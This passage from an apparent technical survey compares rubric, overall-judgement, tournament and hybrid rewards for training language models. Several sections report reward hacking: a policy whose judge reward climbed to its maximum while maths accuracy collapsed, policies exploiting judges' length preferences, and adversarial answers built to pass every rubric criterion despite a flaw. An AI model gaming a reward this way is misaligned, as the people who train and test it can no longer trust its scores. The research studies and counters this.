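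Yin and colleagues also tested POW3R, a method that gives more weight to criteria on which the answers differ, and it beat the plain rubric reward by about 1.5 points. In the *Rubric Dropout* experiments, POW3R did worse than no remedy, scoring 27.0 against 28.2. The results may conflict because of the judge. When GPT-4o-mini grades, many of the differences between answers could be grading mistakes, which POW3R would then give more weight.

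### Requiring evidence in the answer

*MetaRubric* (Fan and Yoon, 2026) deals with judges that consistently give credit for criteria an answer doesn't meet. In one example, a patient asks how often to have checkups after receiving a stent, and the rubric requires the model to ask where the patient lives. The model's answer says only that guidelines differ between regions, but the judge credits it with asking.

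To measure the problem, they took 1,000 training answers that had received credit for a criterion and used GPT-5.5 to delete everything that satisfied that criterion. GPT-4o-mini still gave credit in 82.0% of cases, and GPT-5.4-mini in 69.8%. When only generic sentences were deleted, the two judges still gave credit in 93.1% and 95.0% of cases, respectively. For GPT-4o-mini, removing the required content lowered the rate of credit by only 11 percentage points more than removing generic sentences did.

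Under MetaRubric, the judge gives three scores for each criterion: whether the answer satisfies it, whether the required content is present, and whether the evidence supports that content. The criterion earns the lowest of the three, so if the scores for the stent answer were 1.0, 0.1 and 0.8, it would earn 0.1. A small model also reads the answer and takes a multiple-choice quiz on the facts the answer should contain, and the quiz result adds to the reward. Between training stages, the method clarifies vague criteria and gives more weight to the kinds of criteria the policy often fails, a form of the rubric revision described earlier.

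On PubMedQA, a test of medical research questions with fixed answers, MetaRubric beat ordinary GRPO by 6.0, 6.8 and 20.4 points with three different models. But the best of the other training algorithms trailed MetaRubric by only 1.8, 0.2 and 1.2 points, and each result comes from a single run. Removing the evidence checks while keeping the other parts lowered the HealthBench-Hard score by 1.2 points, so the checks account for only part of the improvement. The checks also rely on the same judge, which may make the same error on an answer three times.

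### Repairing the rubric before training

Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric Armor*, look for omissions before the policy can exploit them. Their method, RubricArmor, repeats the following steps for up to seven rounds:

1. A language model writes an answer that should pass every criterion but has a serious flaw.
2. The judge grades the answer, and a separate model confirms that the flaw is real.
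3. If the attack succeeds, another model revises the rubric.
4. The judge grades the flawed answer again. The method keeps the revision only if the answer now fails a criterion and a reviewing model approves the change.

In one example, a rubric about the capital of France requires only that the answer name Paris. An answer that also places Paris in Asia gets full marks until the method adds a criterion about the location.

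On nine sets of answer pairs, the repaired rubrics identified the better answer 77.1% of the time, compared with 70.1% for rubrics written directly from the prompt and 74.0% for the best other method. Asking a model to list possible flaws without writing a flawed answer gave 71.7%. The rubrics grew only from 4.4 to 4.7 criteria on one benchmark, so the gain didn't come from making them longer.

The training gains were smaller. GRPO on 2,000 prompts raised Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct's length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval from 28.9% to 33.6% with the repaired rubrics and to 32.4% with the best alternative. The repaired rubrics gave the best result in 13 of 15 comparisons across three policies.

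RubricArmor addresses omissions and vague wording, but it can repair only the flaws that its attacking model identifies. A policy that writes thousands of answers during training may find others. If the model that confirms flaws wrongly confirms one, the repair can add a criterion that penalises good answers.

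## Separate criteria compared with an overall judgement

Rubric rewards are based on the assumption that a judge can grade an answer one criterion at a time. In an overall judgement, the judge instead gives the whole answer one score or picks the better of two answers. Experiments comparing these approaches have produced conflicting results, partly because they use different definitions of a good answer.

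### The argument for separate criteria

The argument has three premises:

1. The quality of an answer consists of parts that somebody can list in advance.
2. Each part is easier to judge than the whole.
3. Adding up the scores for the parts gives the quality of the whole.

Suppose an essay on the causes of the First World War has a clear thesis, covers the alliances and the naval race, cites its sources and answers an objection. It meets every criterion on the list but is dull. If dullness matters and isn't on the list, the first premise is false. A teacher could add "is interesting to read", but a judge can decide that only by responding to the essay as a whole, so applying the new criterion is no easier than making an overall judgement.

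The third premise is doubtful for a legal opinion that finds the right statute, applies it correctly and estimates the damages, but overlooks that the deadline for suing has passed. If the opinion meets nine of ten equally weighted criteria, it scores 0.9, although the client can't act on any of it. The sprained-ankle rubric had the same weakness. A veto helps only if whoever wrote the rubric thought of deadlines.

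Adding up scores for separate criteria can also penalise one mistake several times. In *SoK*, a review of methods for grading legal answers, Nagl (2026) explains that German examination law forbids this. If later reasoning is wrong only because of an earlier decision, the examiner may not penalise it again. A weighted sum repeats the penalty whenever several criteria depend on the same step. Nagl found no test of how automatic graders handle such errors.

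The second premise has better support, at least for concrete criteria. *Designing Reliable LLM-Assisted Rubric Scoring for Constructed Responses* (2026), a study of physics exams, found that a model agreed with instructors more closely on well-defined skills, such as converting between vector forms, than on criteria that needed interpretation. People's overall grades are also noisy. Nagl cites a 1968 study in which 17 law professors graded the same essays without a scoring guide. A single professor's grades had a reliability of 0.58, compared with 0.96 for the average of all 17.

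Separate scores help only if the judge scores each criterion separately. A grader's general impression can influence every score, which psychologists call a halo effect. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) gives this as a reason for asking a judge about one criterion at a time. *LLM Judges Can Encode More About Summary Quality Than Their Scores Report* (2026) measured how closely the scores for four criteria agreed on the same summaries, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance. The average was 0.45 for crowd workers, who came close to giving each summary the same score on all four criteria, and 0.05 for experts. Two judge models were near the experts' average, but they separated the criteria differently from the experts. One model's scores for coherence and fluency agreed at 0.53, compared with −0.17 for the experts' scores.

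### Lawyers' scores and preferences in JudgmentBench

In *JudgmentBench*, Yang, Chen and colleagues (2026) compared rubric scores with preferences on 30 realistic legal tasks. To create a ranking that came from neither method, they instructed Claude Opus 4.6 to write answers to each task that were "excellent", "good" or "intermediate" in six respects, including depth, precision and completeness. It wrote 50 versions at each level.

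Fifty-one lawyers then evaluated the answers. For each task, a lawyer either scored one answer from each level with an expert-written rubric or chose the better answer in each of the three possible pairs. The researchers pooled the results for each task and computed their rank correlation with the intended order.

| Measure | Rubric scores | Comparison in pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Average rank correlation after pooling | 0.150 | 0.908 |
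| Single judgements that match the intended order | 54.2% | 66.9% |
| Median time per judgement | 4.7 minutes | 1.9 minutes |

The correlations pool many judgements, so they make the gap look larger than it is for a single one. Each task had about 17 comparisons for each pair of levels. If each comparison is right 67% of the time and the errors are independent, the majority is right about 93% of the time. Individual rubric scores were so close to 50% accuracy that pooling helped them little. More scores wouldn't necessarily help either, because the average would converge on the rubric's own ordering, which may differ from the intended one.

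The individual criteria rarely separated excellent answers from intermediate ones. On a given criterion, the two answers received equal scores in 75.4% of comparisons. The excellent answer scored higher in 14.1% and lower in 10.5%.

Length makes the comparison less fair, because the answer from the higher level was also the longer one in 99.3% of pairs. A rule that always picked the longer answer would have been much more accurate than the lawyers. To test the effect of length, Yang and colleagues had 12 lawyers rejudge 300 of their earlier pairs after replacing the weaker answer with a new version longer than the excellent one. The share of preferences for the excellent answer fell from 70.3% to 43.7%.

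The researchers estimated the two effects with a simple model, in which $L$ is the effect of length and $Q$ the effect of everything else:

$$0.703 = 0.5 + Q + L, \qquad 0.437 = 0.5 + Q - L$$

The solution is $L = 0.133$ and $Q = 0.070$, so about two-thirds of the original advantage over chance was associated with length. For answers of equal length, the model predicts that lawyers would prefer the excellent one 57.0% of the time. This is slightly above the 54.2% for rubric scores, although the rubric figure isn't corrected for length and covers all the lawyers. Length isn't purely a bias here, since a longer legal answer may contain more useful analysis, and lengthening the weaker answer may also have improved it.

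The intended order may not match legal quality either. Lawyers with four to seven years of experience preferred the higher-level answer in 74.3% of comparisons, compared with 55.7% for those with at least 20 years. The most experienced group had only seven lawyers, so this is weak evidence at most. When GPT-5.4 applied the rubrics, the excellent answers earned more positive points than the intermediate ones (10.3 to 9.4) but also lost more for faults (3.0 to 1.9). If those faults were real, the lower scores were justified. Ignoring the deductions raised the share of tasks on which GPT-5.4's scores put excellent above intermediate from 37% to 83%, but made little difference to the lawyers' scores.

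JudgmentBench is good evidence that these rubrics did not capture the differences its authors created, but weaker evidence that comparison is a better measure of legal work. All eight judge models in the study also matched the intended order more often by comparison than by rubric, but a model that favours long answers would do the same.

### Judging item by item

An overall judge can also use a rubric, as in implicit aggregation. Zhang (2026), in *Atomic and Holistic LLM Judges for Reference-Grounded Support Labels*, gave judge models a question, a reference and an answer, and asked whether the reference supported the answer fully, partly or not at all. An answer that omitted part of the reference counted as partly supported. One judge used a rubric covering correctness and completeness but gave only an overall verdict. Another listed the claims in the answer and checked each one. A third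 listed the claims in the reference and checked whether the answer contained them.

The table gives accuracy on ASQA, a set of questions whose full answers contain several facts.

| Judge model | Overall, with rubric | Claims in the answer | Claims in the reference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 85.0% | 77.8% | 97.5% |
| GPT-4.1 | 72.0% | 56.5% | 93.3% |
| Gemini Flash Lite | 69.8% | 55.0% | 86.8% |

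Checking only the claims an answer makes works badly here because it misses what the answer omits. An answer that correctly states only one of the reference's four facts passes every check. Checking the answer against a list of the reference's claims catches these omissions. This method beats the overall judge by 12.5 to 21.3 points and uses 28 to 29% more tokens. A rubric written from a reference answer works similarly, so the overall judge's advantage over a judge that checks the answer's own claims is not an argument against rubrics in general.

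On TruthfulQA, where the bad answers are common misconceptions, checking the answer's claims was at least as accurate as overall judgement with every model. With Gemini Flash Lite, checking claims was 96.3% accurate and overall judgement was 93.0% accurate. Checking claims one at a time may make it easier to spot a contradiction.

The ASQA labels are strict and artificial. The fully supported answers are exact copies of the references, and the partly supported ones contain half of the required facts. Zhang labelled 60 answers by hand and accepted nine that the automatic labels had marked as incomplete. One of the nine gave the date the 13th Amendment was ratified but not the date it was passed. Under the hand labels, the judge that checked the answer's claims beat the overall judge by one or two answers, and the judge that checked the reference's claims came last. Developers therefore need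 to decide whether a short, correct answer is good enough before they choose a judging method.

Criteria did better in *From Production Traffic to Post-Training* (2026), a study of a company's own language model. When the judge compared pairs of answers without criteria, its agreement with human annotators on content generation was a kappa of 0.49. Agreement rose to 0.79 when the judge marked each criterion as passed or failed before giving an overall verdict. This method combines both approaches, because the judge considers each criterion but doesn't have to add up the results.

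Splitting a rubric into parts doesn't reliably help by itself. *Quantifying the Statistical Effect of Rubric Modifications on Human-Autorater Agreement* (2026) found no consistent advantage for separate criteria and attributed the mixed results to the complexity of the instructions and the rule for combining scores. *Agreement Without Alignment* (2026) found that presenting a rubric as a list of sub-criteria slightly lowered agreement between judge models, from 0.577 to 0.556 on a set of summaries. A longer procedure for clarifying the rubric raised agreement among the judges but not their agreement with human experts.

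### Errors among the best answers

Even a rubric that ranks most answers correctly can fail on the few best ones. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Chasing the Tail*, argue that these errors do the most damage. If training maximises reward minus a KL penalty with weight $\lambda$, the ideal trained policy is

$$\pi(y) \propto \pi_0(y)\, e^{r(y)/\lambda}$$

where $\pi_0$ is the starting policy. With $\lambda = 0.1$, training multiplies the probability of an answer with a reward of 0.95 by about 8,100 times as much as that of an answer with a reward of 0.05. The trained policy therefore writes mostly high-reward answers, and mistakes about poor answers hardly matter.

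To calculate the effect, the researchers assume that the true quality of the starting policy's answers is spread evenly from 0 to 1, and that the reward is some rearrangement of that quality. If $f^{-1}(u)$ is the true quality of an answer with reward $u$, the average quality after training is

$$\frac{\int_0^1 f^{-1}(u)\, e^{u/\lambda}\, du}{\lambda\,(e^{1/\lambda} - 1)}$$

With $\lambda = 0.1$, a perfect reward raises average quality from 0.50 to 0.90. A reward that reverses the order of the worst half of the answers also gives 0.90, but one that reverses the order of the best half gives 0.60.

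The calculation gives all answers of equal quality the same reward, so it leaves out an important kind of error. A real judge may overrate a particular style, and the policy could learn to exploit this.

Strong answers can also tie because they all get the top score on every criterion, and judges may be less consistent about them. In *Autorubric* (2026), the kappa between two judge models was 0.654 for answers from the weakest of three research systems and 0.398 for those from the strongest. But kappa tends to fall when most verdicts are the same, so harder judgements may not explain the whole difference.

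Zhang and colleagues broke such ties by improving the rubrics. GPT-4.1 wrote an initial rubric from the prompt, compared two answers and added criteria that distinguished them. When they used several rounds, each started from the two answers that scored highest on the current rubric. In one medical example, the answers tied until the model added a criterion requiring urgent imaging to confirm the diagnosis.

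The researchers used the rubrics to train Qwen3-8B-Base with GRPO. The "good" answers came from Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, the "great" ones from the stronger Gemini 2.5 Pro, and the "diverse" set from several strong models. The win rates are against Qwen3-8B, a further-trained version of the same model, with GPT-4.1 as the judge.

| Rubric | General requests, win rate | Health, win rate | HealthBench | Finance, win rate |
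|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt only | 31.3% | 21.7% | 30.0% | 37.2% |
| One good pair | 33.5% | 22.4% | 29.1% | 39.1% |
| One great pair | 36.8% | 26.5% | 31.6% | 42.2% |
| Four great pairs | 38.7% | 31.4% | 33.5% | 48.9% |
| Four great, diverse pairs | 39.7% | 34.4% | 35.1% | 49.6% |

Better answers led to more useful rubrics in every column. In longer runs, the win rate with the initial rubrics peaked early and then fell quickly, while with the rubrics from four diverse pairs it declined much later. Using GPT-4.1 both to write the rubrics and to judge the win rates may exaggerate the gains, but the same trend appears on HealthBench, whose criteria come from physicians.

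The results fit the theory only loosely. On pairs of strong answers, the initial rubrics agreed with GPT-4.1's preference 40.3% of the time, and agreement rose to 49.2% with four great pairs. Ties count as mistakes, so these figures are not worse than guessing. The diverse pairs gave slightly lower agreement, 47.9%, but produced the better policy. The great answers may also have helped by adding facts to the rubric, as a reference answer does.

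### What the CARMO theorem proves

*CARMO* (Gupta, Shandilya and colleagues, 2024) gives a theoretical argument against using one fixed rubric for every request. According to its theorem, for any finite set of criteria, some true reward has zero correlation with every weighted sum of those criteria. In that case, the best prediction such a sum can make is the same number for every answer.

Suppose letters are judged on two criteria, a formal greeting and a formal closing. All four combinations are equally common, and the reader cares only that the greeting and closing match in formality.

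| Formal greeting | Formal closing | True reward |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 0 | 0 | 1 |

Letters with a formal greeting have an average true reward of 0.5, and so do letters without one. The same is true of the closing. Neither criterion is correlated with the true reward, so no weighted sum of the two can be correlated with it.

The general proof uses the same idea. It treats each criterion as a vector with one score for every possible answer. A few criteria span only a few dimensions, so if there are enough different answers, some direction is at right angles to every criterion. A true reward in that direction has no correlation with any of the criteria.

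The theorem shows that such a reward exists, but not that real tasks have one. In the theorem, the criteria are fixed first and the reward is then chosen so that they fail to capture it, whereas people who write rubrics start with some idea of what makes an answer good and choose criteria to match. In the example, adding a third criterion for a matching greeting and closing would recover the true reward exactly. So would a non-linear rule using the original two criteria, which the theorem doesn't rule out because it covers only weighted sums.

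It also applies to the method that Gupta and colleagues propose, in which a model writes new criteria for each request, because each of those rubrics is finite too. They acknowledge that their theorems illustrate how fixed criteria can fail and do not show that they perform poorly in practice. The survey by Chen and colleagues goes further, citing the work as showing that fixed rubrics approximate complex reward functions poorly.

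### Tournaments within a group

GRPO needs only relative scores for the answers in a group, so a judge can compare them directly. *Tournament-GRPO* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) uses a knockout tournament. The policy writes eight research reports for one prompt. A judge with a rubric picks the better report in each of four random pairs, and the winners meet in the next round. A report earns one point per win.

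One tournament takes seven judge calls and gives the eight reports 3, 2, 1, 1, 0, 0, 0 and 0 points. The second-best report has a one-in-seven chance of meeting the best in the first round and earning nothing, so the method repeats the tournament with new pairs and adds up the points. Comparing every pair takes 28 calls, while scoring each report separately takes eight.

The researchers trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and tested it on Deep Research Bench, a set of tasks that require long reports.

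| Reward | Judge calls per prompt | Training time | Score after one pass | Score after two passes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate scores, average of five methods | 8 | 11 hours | 39.0 | 39.8 |
| All pairs | 28 | 89 hours | 46.3 | 50.6 |
| One tournament | 7 | 60 hours | 42.4 | 50.2 |
| Two tournaments | 14 | 63 hours | 51.0 | 53.0 |
| Three tournaments | 21 | 68 hours | 52.3 | 47.8 |
| Four tournaments | 28 | 73 hours | 46.3 | 55.0 |

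The number of calls is a poor predictor of training time. Training with one tournament took five times as long as with separate scoring, even though the tournament needs fewer calls. This is probably because each call covers two long reports and each round can't start until the previous one finishes.

The best tournament design scored 55.09, which is 4.38 points above the strongest alternative, GDPO, at 50.71. The paper reports a gain of 4.52 points because it measures from the score for comparing all pairs, 50.57. GDPO standardises the rewards for each criterion separately before combining them, which may explain why it did so much better than the other separate-scoring methods.

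The scores also rise and fall irregularly as the number of tournaments increases. Each result comes from a single run, and Yang and colleagues tested ten tournament designs, so picking the best one probably overstates the benefit. The same 72-billion-parameter Qwen model provided both the training rewards and the test scores.

A single tournament gives the winner an advantage of +2.02 and each of the four first-round losers −0.83, even if all eight reports are equally good. Repeating the tournament averages out random choices, but it would strengthen the effect of a consistent preference for longer reports. The results from JudgmentBench suggest that such a preference is a real risk.

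### Counting errors

When many different answers are acceptable, it may be easier to list what is wrong with an answer than what a good one must contain. In the video-script experiments described earlier, criteria about flaws worked better than criteria about qualities. *When Rubrics Fail* (Ikezogwo, Seyfioglu and colleagues, 2026) tested a reward based on errors for virtual try-on, in which a model edits a photograph so that a person appears to wear a chosen garment. The fabric can hang in many realistic ways, but a wrong sleeve length is clearly a mistake.

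Their method, Implicit Error Counting, instructs the judge to count errors in five areas, such as the garment's shape, its colour and pattern, and the lighting. The judge returns a score from 0 to 1 for each area, with lower scores for more numerous or more serious errors, but doesn't have to list the errors. The reward is the average of the five scores. A final step puts the rewards for different prompts on a similar scale without changing their order within a group.

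The table shows the average number of errors after training, weighted by severity. Half of the test used photographs of garments lying flat, and the other half used photographs of people wearing them.

| Reward | Flat garment | Worn garment |
|---|---|---|
| No reinforcement learning | 6.02 | 5.49 |
| Explicit list of errors | 6.03 | 5.72 |
| Rubric | 5.60 | 5.53 |
| One overall score | 5.37 | 5.28 |
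| Implicit error counting | 5.31 | 5.20 |

Explicit lists of errors failed because the judge was inconsistent. It might find no errors in one image and seventeen in a nearly identical one, which GRPO would treat as a large difference in quality. The rubrics also did worse than a single overall score. They were written without a reference image, so their criteria were often too general to catch specific faults.

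Implicit error counting used 12 judge calls for a group of 12 images, while the rubric reward used 24 because it included a call to write a separate rubric for each image. Writing one rubric per prompt and using it for the whole group, as most of the text experiments do, would reduce the rubric reward's total to 13 calls.

Training on error counts came first when the test used rubric scores or overall scores, as well as when it counted errors, which naturally favours a policy trained to avoid them. A judge from another model family ranked the methods in the same order by error count. There is little evidence from people. In 25 cases, the image with the fewest errors was the annotators' favourite 60% of the time, compared with 30% for the image with the best rubric score. Those images came from the model before reinforcement learning, so nobody has checked whether people prefer the results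 of training on error counts.

Ikezogwo and colleagues tested the method only on clothing images. Applying it to text is harder because a policy writing medical advice could avoid errors by writing very little, whereas a try-on image always has to show the garment. The judge would have to count missing information as an error, so it would need a way to determine what the answer should contain.

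## Combining rule-based and learned rewards

A fixed check is rarely wrong when it accepts an answer, but it covers only what a program can test. A reward model or a judge can score any answer, but a policy can learn to exploit its mistakes. Many developers therefore use both, though some ways of combining them let a policy offset a failed check with a high score from the reward model or judge.

*Hybrid Reinforcement* (Tao, Kulikov et al., 2025) compared rule-based and learned scorers on 750 answers to mathematics problems whose solutions are hard for a program to check. For the reward model, an answer counted as correct if its score passed a threshold.

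| Scorer | Correct answers it accepts | Accepted answers that are correct |
|---|---|---|
| Strictest rule-based checker | 10.1% | 97.5% |
| Best rule-based checker | 68.4% | 100% |
| Reward model, low threshold | 91.7% | 67.7% |
| Reward model, high threshold | 62.4% | 78.5% |

Even at the high threshold, the reward model is less dependable than a rule. It accepts fewer correct answers than the best checker does, and over a fifth of the answers it accepts are wrong.

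Training makes such errors worse. *PAPO* (Tan, Yu et al., 2026) trained Qwen2.5-7B on mathematics with only a judge's score for reasoning quality as the reward. Accuracy on OlympiadBench, a set of competition problems, reached 44.0% by step 300. The answers then grew much longer, and after step 600 accuracy fell from 29.6% to 2.4% within 100 steps, while the reward rose to its maximum.

### Five ways to combine two scores

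Suppose a prompt asks for the dose of a medicine. A program checks the dose and returns 1 or 0, and a reward model scores the whole answer from 0 to 1. Answer A gives the right dose in one terse sentence and gets 0.4 from the reward model. Answer B gives the right dose with a clear explanation and gets 0.7. Answer C gives the wrong dose with a polished explanation and gets 0.9.

A developer could combine the scores in any of these ways:

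- A weighted sum adds them, here with a weight of 0.3 on the check and 0.7 on the reward model.
- A gate, or veto, gives zero to an answer that fails the check and leaves the weighted sum of the others unchanged.
- A product multiplies them.
- Routing sends each criterion to the scorer that suits it. Here the program checks the dose (weight 0.3), and a judge decides only whether the answer explains how to take the medicine (weight 0.7), which B and C do.
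- Ranking within verdicts uses the reward model only to order answers on which the check agrees. Here wrong answers earn between −0.1 and 0.1 and correct ones between 0.9 and 1.1.

| Combination | Reward: A | B | C | Advantage: A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weighted sum | 0.58 | 0.79 | 0.63 | −0.97 | +1.38 | −0.41 |
| Gate | 0.58 | 0.79 | 0 | +0.37 | +1.00 | −1.37 |
| Product | 0.40 | 0.70 | 0 | +0.12 | +1.16 | −1.28 |
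| Routing | 0.30 | 1.00 | 0.70 | −1.28 | +1.16 | +0.12 |
| Ranking within verdicts | 0.90 | 1.10 | −0.10 | +0.51 | +0.89 | −1.40 |

With the weighted sum, training discourages the correct answer A more than the wrong answer C. A weight above 0.5 on the check would prevent this, but few developers give one check that much weight when a rubric has many other criteria.

C gets a reward of 0 under both the gate and the product. The two methods differ for a correct answer with a reward model score of 0, which would get 0.3 under the gate but 0 under the product, the same as a wrong answer.

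Routing makes the dose check reliable, but C's explanation can still offset its wrong dose in the combined reward unless the developer adds a gate.

*Skywork R1V2* (Chris, Wei and colleagues, 2025) used the simplest combination, an unweighted sum of a rule-based score, a reward model's score and a format score, to train a model that reasons about images and text. The reward model was meant to limit the loss of general ability that often comes with training on reasoning. The trained model scored 78.9% on AIME 2024 and 73.6% on MMMU, a test of college-level questions with images. Those results also depend on a separate stage of preference training and a buffer of reused examples, so they don't show how much the combined reward contributed.

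### Why a small spread can suddenly dominate

A plain sum gives more influence to whichever reward varies more within the group. Suppose two answers are correct and earn 1, two are wrong and earn 0, and in each pair one answer has a similarity to the reference of 0.63 and the other 0.61. The sums are 1.63, 1.61, 0.63 and 0.61, and the advantages are +1.02, +0.98, −0.98 and −1.02. The difference in similarity changes an advantage by only 0.04.

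If all four answers are correct, the sums are 1.63, 1.61, 1.63 and 1.61. The standard deviation falls from 0.50 to 0.01, and the advantages become +1, −1, +1 and −1. The same 0.02 difference in similarity now changes an advantage by 2, 50 times as much as before.

Lowering the weight on similarity doesn't help in that group. With a weight of 0.1, the sums would be 1.063 and 1.061, and the advantages would still be +1 and −1. A lower weight reduces a noisy score's influence only when the other rewards differ within the group. Groups where the other rewards are equal become more common as the policy improves. In Tan and colleagues' experiment with a correctness check alone, the share of answers with an advantage of zero rose from about 40% to 69% during training. If they had added a similarity score, it would have determined the advantages of most answers by the end.

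The sum can also hide differences between answers. *GDPO* (Liu, Dong and colleagues, 2026) gives an example with two answers and two yes-or-no rewards. If the first answer earns neither reward and the second earns one, the totals are 0 and 1. If the second earns both, the totals are 0 and 2. GRPO gives advantages of −1 and +1 in both cases, so meeting two requirements counts no more than meeting one.

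### Standardising each reward separately

GDPO, the method that Liu and colleagues propose, standardises each reward within the group before adding them:

$$A_i = \sum_k w_k\,\frac{r_{k,i} - \text{mean}(r_k)}{\text{std}(r_k)}$$

Here $r_{k,i}$ is reward $k$ of answer $i$ and $w_k$ is its weight. The totals of 0 and 1 now give advantages of −1 and +1, and the totals of 0 and 2 give −2 and +2. A final step rescales the advantages across the whole batch so that adding more rewards doesn't make the updates larger.

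GDPO doesn't resolve every tie. Suppose two of three answers earn only the first reward and the third earns only the second, so that every total is 1. With equal weights, the first reward contributes +0.71, +0.71 and −1.41, and the second contributes −0.71, −0.71 and +1.41. The advantages are therefore all zero, although Liu and colleagues give this as a case in which GDPO still produces a training signal.

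Standardising the scores separately also gives a nearly constant score full influence in every group, even when the answers differ in correctness. The table uses the same two correct and two wrong answers as before. The last column standardises similarity among the correct answers only and ignores it for the wrong ones.

| Correct | Similarity | Advantage, plain sum | Advantage, separate | Advantage, separate among correct answers |
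|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | 0.63 | +1.02 | +2 | +2 |
| Yes | 0.61 | +0.98 | 0 | 0 |
| No | 0.63 | −0.98 | 0 | −1 |
| No | 0.61 | −1.02 | −2 | −1 |

In the fourth column, a wrong answer gets the same advantage as a correct one because its similarity is 0.02 higher. If that difference is noise, separate standardisation does more harm than the plain sum.

Liu and colleagues tested GDPO with rewards that a program can compute, so their results are about the scale of rewards rather than the weaknesses of learned scores. On a tool-calling task, where a model has to call software functions with the right arguments, accuracy averaged 32.8% with GDPO and 30.2% with GRPO over five runs of a 1.5-billion-parameter model. The share of correctly formatted answers was 80.7% with GDPO and 76.3% with GRPO. When they instead dropped the division by the standard deviation, 0% of answers were correctly formatted.

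Another experiment rewarded a 7-billion-parameter reasoning model for correct answers and for staying under 4,000 tokens. In the gated version, an answer could earn the length reward only if it was correct.

| Length reward | Method | AIME accuracy | Answers over the limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (before training) | – | 55.4% | 85.6% |
| Ungated | GRPO | 50.2% | 2.1% |
| Ungated | GDPO | 53.1% | 0.2% |
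| Gated | GRPO | 53.3% | 29.2% |
| Gated | GDPO | 57.7% | 12.3% |

The ungated reward shortened the answers but lowered accuracy. Cutting its weight to 0.75 or 0.5 changed the share of overlong AIME answers by at most 1.3 points, and only a weight of 0.25 had a clear effect. Liu and colleagues explain that a policy tends to optimize the easier reward regardless of its weight. The gate prevents this because a short wrong answer gets no reward. AIME is a small test, but with the gated reward GDPO also beat GRPO on four other mathematics benchmarks, by 0.2 to 3.0 points.

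Giving one reward component a much larger weight than the others can make training visibly unstable and lower the final scores. This happened in *SAVeR$^2$* (2026), which trains reasoning models to handle unsafe requests, when one component had four times the weight of the others.

### Judging the reasoning only when the answer is correct

Tan and colleagues' method, PAPO, combines a correctness check with a learned score by standardising them separately. A program checks the final answer, and GPT-OSS-20B grades the reasoning of correct answers as 0, 0.5 or 1, using a reference solution for comparison. PAPO standardises correctness over the whole group and the reasoning grade over the correct answers only, as in the last column of the similarity example. It then adds the two, so a wrong answer can't gain anything from the reasoning grade.

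The researchers trained Qwen2.5-7B on 20,000 mathematics problems, with eight answers per problem. The figures are accuracies at each run's best checkpoint.

| Reward | OlympiadBench | MATH-500 | AIME 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness only | 46.3% | 80.2% | 10.8% |
| Correctness × judge | 46.7% | 80.2% | 12.1% |
| Separate, judge's score standardised over all answers | 49.6% | 81.2% | 12.5% |
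| PAPO | 51.3% | 82.3% | 15.8% |

The product prevented the collapse that occurred with the judge alone, but hardly improved on the correctness check. Tan and colleagues partly attribute this to groups in which every answer is correct and the judge's scores are similar. Such groups can't explain the difference from PAPO, because the product and PAPO give identical advantages in them. The difference must start in groups with both correct and incorrect answers. If four of eight answers are correct and the judge gives two of those 1 and the other two 0.5, the higher-scored pair's advantage exceeds the other pair's by 1.2 under the product and by 2 under PAPO.

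PAPO beat the correctness check in 28 of 30 comparisons across five models and six benchmarks, with three runs for each. Two control experiments suggest that the content of the judge's score matters. When random numbers replaced the score, results were worse than with correctness alone. When answer length replaced it, accuracy on OlympiadBench briefly reached 47.0% and then fell to 40.5%.

The judge also agreed with the majority of three human annotators on 94.6% of 332 correct answers. These came from the 7B model on MATH-500, so the figure may not hold for text that training has optimized for the judge's score. PAPO's answers did grow to about 4,600 tokens, though accuracy also rose.

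PAPO always gives a correct answer a higher advantage than a wrong one in groups of eight, but not always in larger groups. If 12 of 16 answers are correct and the judge scores one of them lower than the other 11, that answer's advantage is 0.58 for correctness minus 3.32 for the judge's score, or −2.74, while a wrong answer gets −1.73. With larger groups, a developer could lower the weight on the judge's part of the advantage, although halving it lowered the OlympiadBench score by about three points with groups of eight.

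Other projects standardise each reward separately, for different reasons. Wang and colleagues, who trained a role-playing model on film clips, standardise BERTScore and three other rewards before combining them because their scales differ. *Adaptive-Group Process Rewards for GUI Agents* (2026) adds a standardised score for each step of a task to the standardised result of the whole attempt, so useful and redundant clicks in the same attempt can receive different advantages.

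### OpenAI's Rule-Based Rewards

An earlier solution to the problem of scale was to fit the weights to examples. *Rule Based Rewards for Language Model Safety* (Mu, Helyar and colleagues, 2024) describes how OpenAI trained models to refuse dangerous requests without refusing harmless ones. OpenAI's researchers had found that human annotators' safety labels could make a model overcautious and that changing the policy meant collecting new labels.

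They broke the desired behaviour into propositions, which are true-or-false statements about an answer, such as "contains a short apology" or "uses judgmental language". Rules then rank combinations of propositions. For a request the model should refuse, a refusal with a brief apology ranks highest, a judgmental refusal ranks lower, and an answer with the dangerous content ranks lowest.

Despite the name, a language model rather than a fixed program checks these propositions. It reads the answer, and the reward uses the probability it gives to "yes". The method is therefore closer to a rubric than to a verifiable reward, and Chen and colleagues classify it as a rubric in their survey. The smallest grader model judged 44% of the propositions correctly and the largest 94%.

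The total reward for an answer $c$ to a prompt $p$ is

$$R(p,c) = R_{\text{RM}}(p,c) + \sum_i w_i\,\phi_i(p,c)$$

where $R_{\text{RM}}$ is the score of a reward model trained on helpfulness and each $\phi_i$ is a probability from the grader. The weights $w_i$ come from synthetic answers whose correct order follows from the rules. For a better answer $a$ and a worse answer $b$, fitting minimises the average of

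$$\max\big(0,\; 1 + R(p,b) - R(p,a)\big)$$

The loss is zero once the better answer's total reward is at least 1 higher than the worse one's. Suppose the reward model scores a polite refusal 1.0 and a judgmental one 1.4, and the grader estimates the probability that each is judgmental at 0.1 and 0.9. If the weight on being judgmental is −0.5, both answers total 0.95 and the loss is 1. If the weight is −2, they total 0.8 and −0.4 and the loss is zero. Fitting therefore makes the weights large enough to outweigh the reward model's scores where those conflict with the rules. Fitting takes a few minutes on a laptop, and the researchers needed only 518 hand-labelled answers to tune the grader's prompts.

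They trained with PPO and compared the result with two baselines. The table shows the human evaluation.

| Reward | No unsafe content | No needless refusal | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness reward model | 93.6% | 98.1% | 95.8 |
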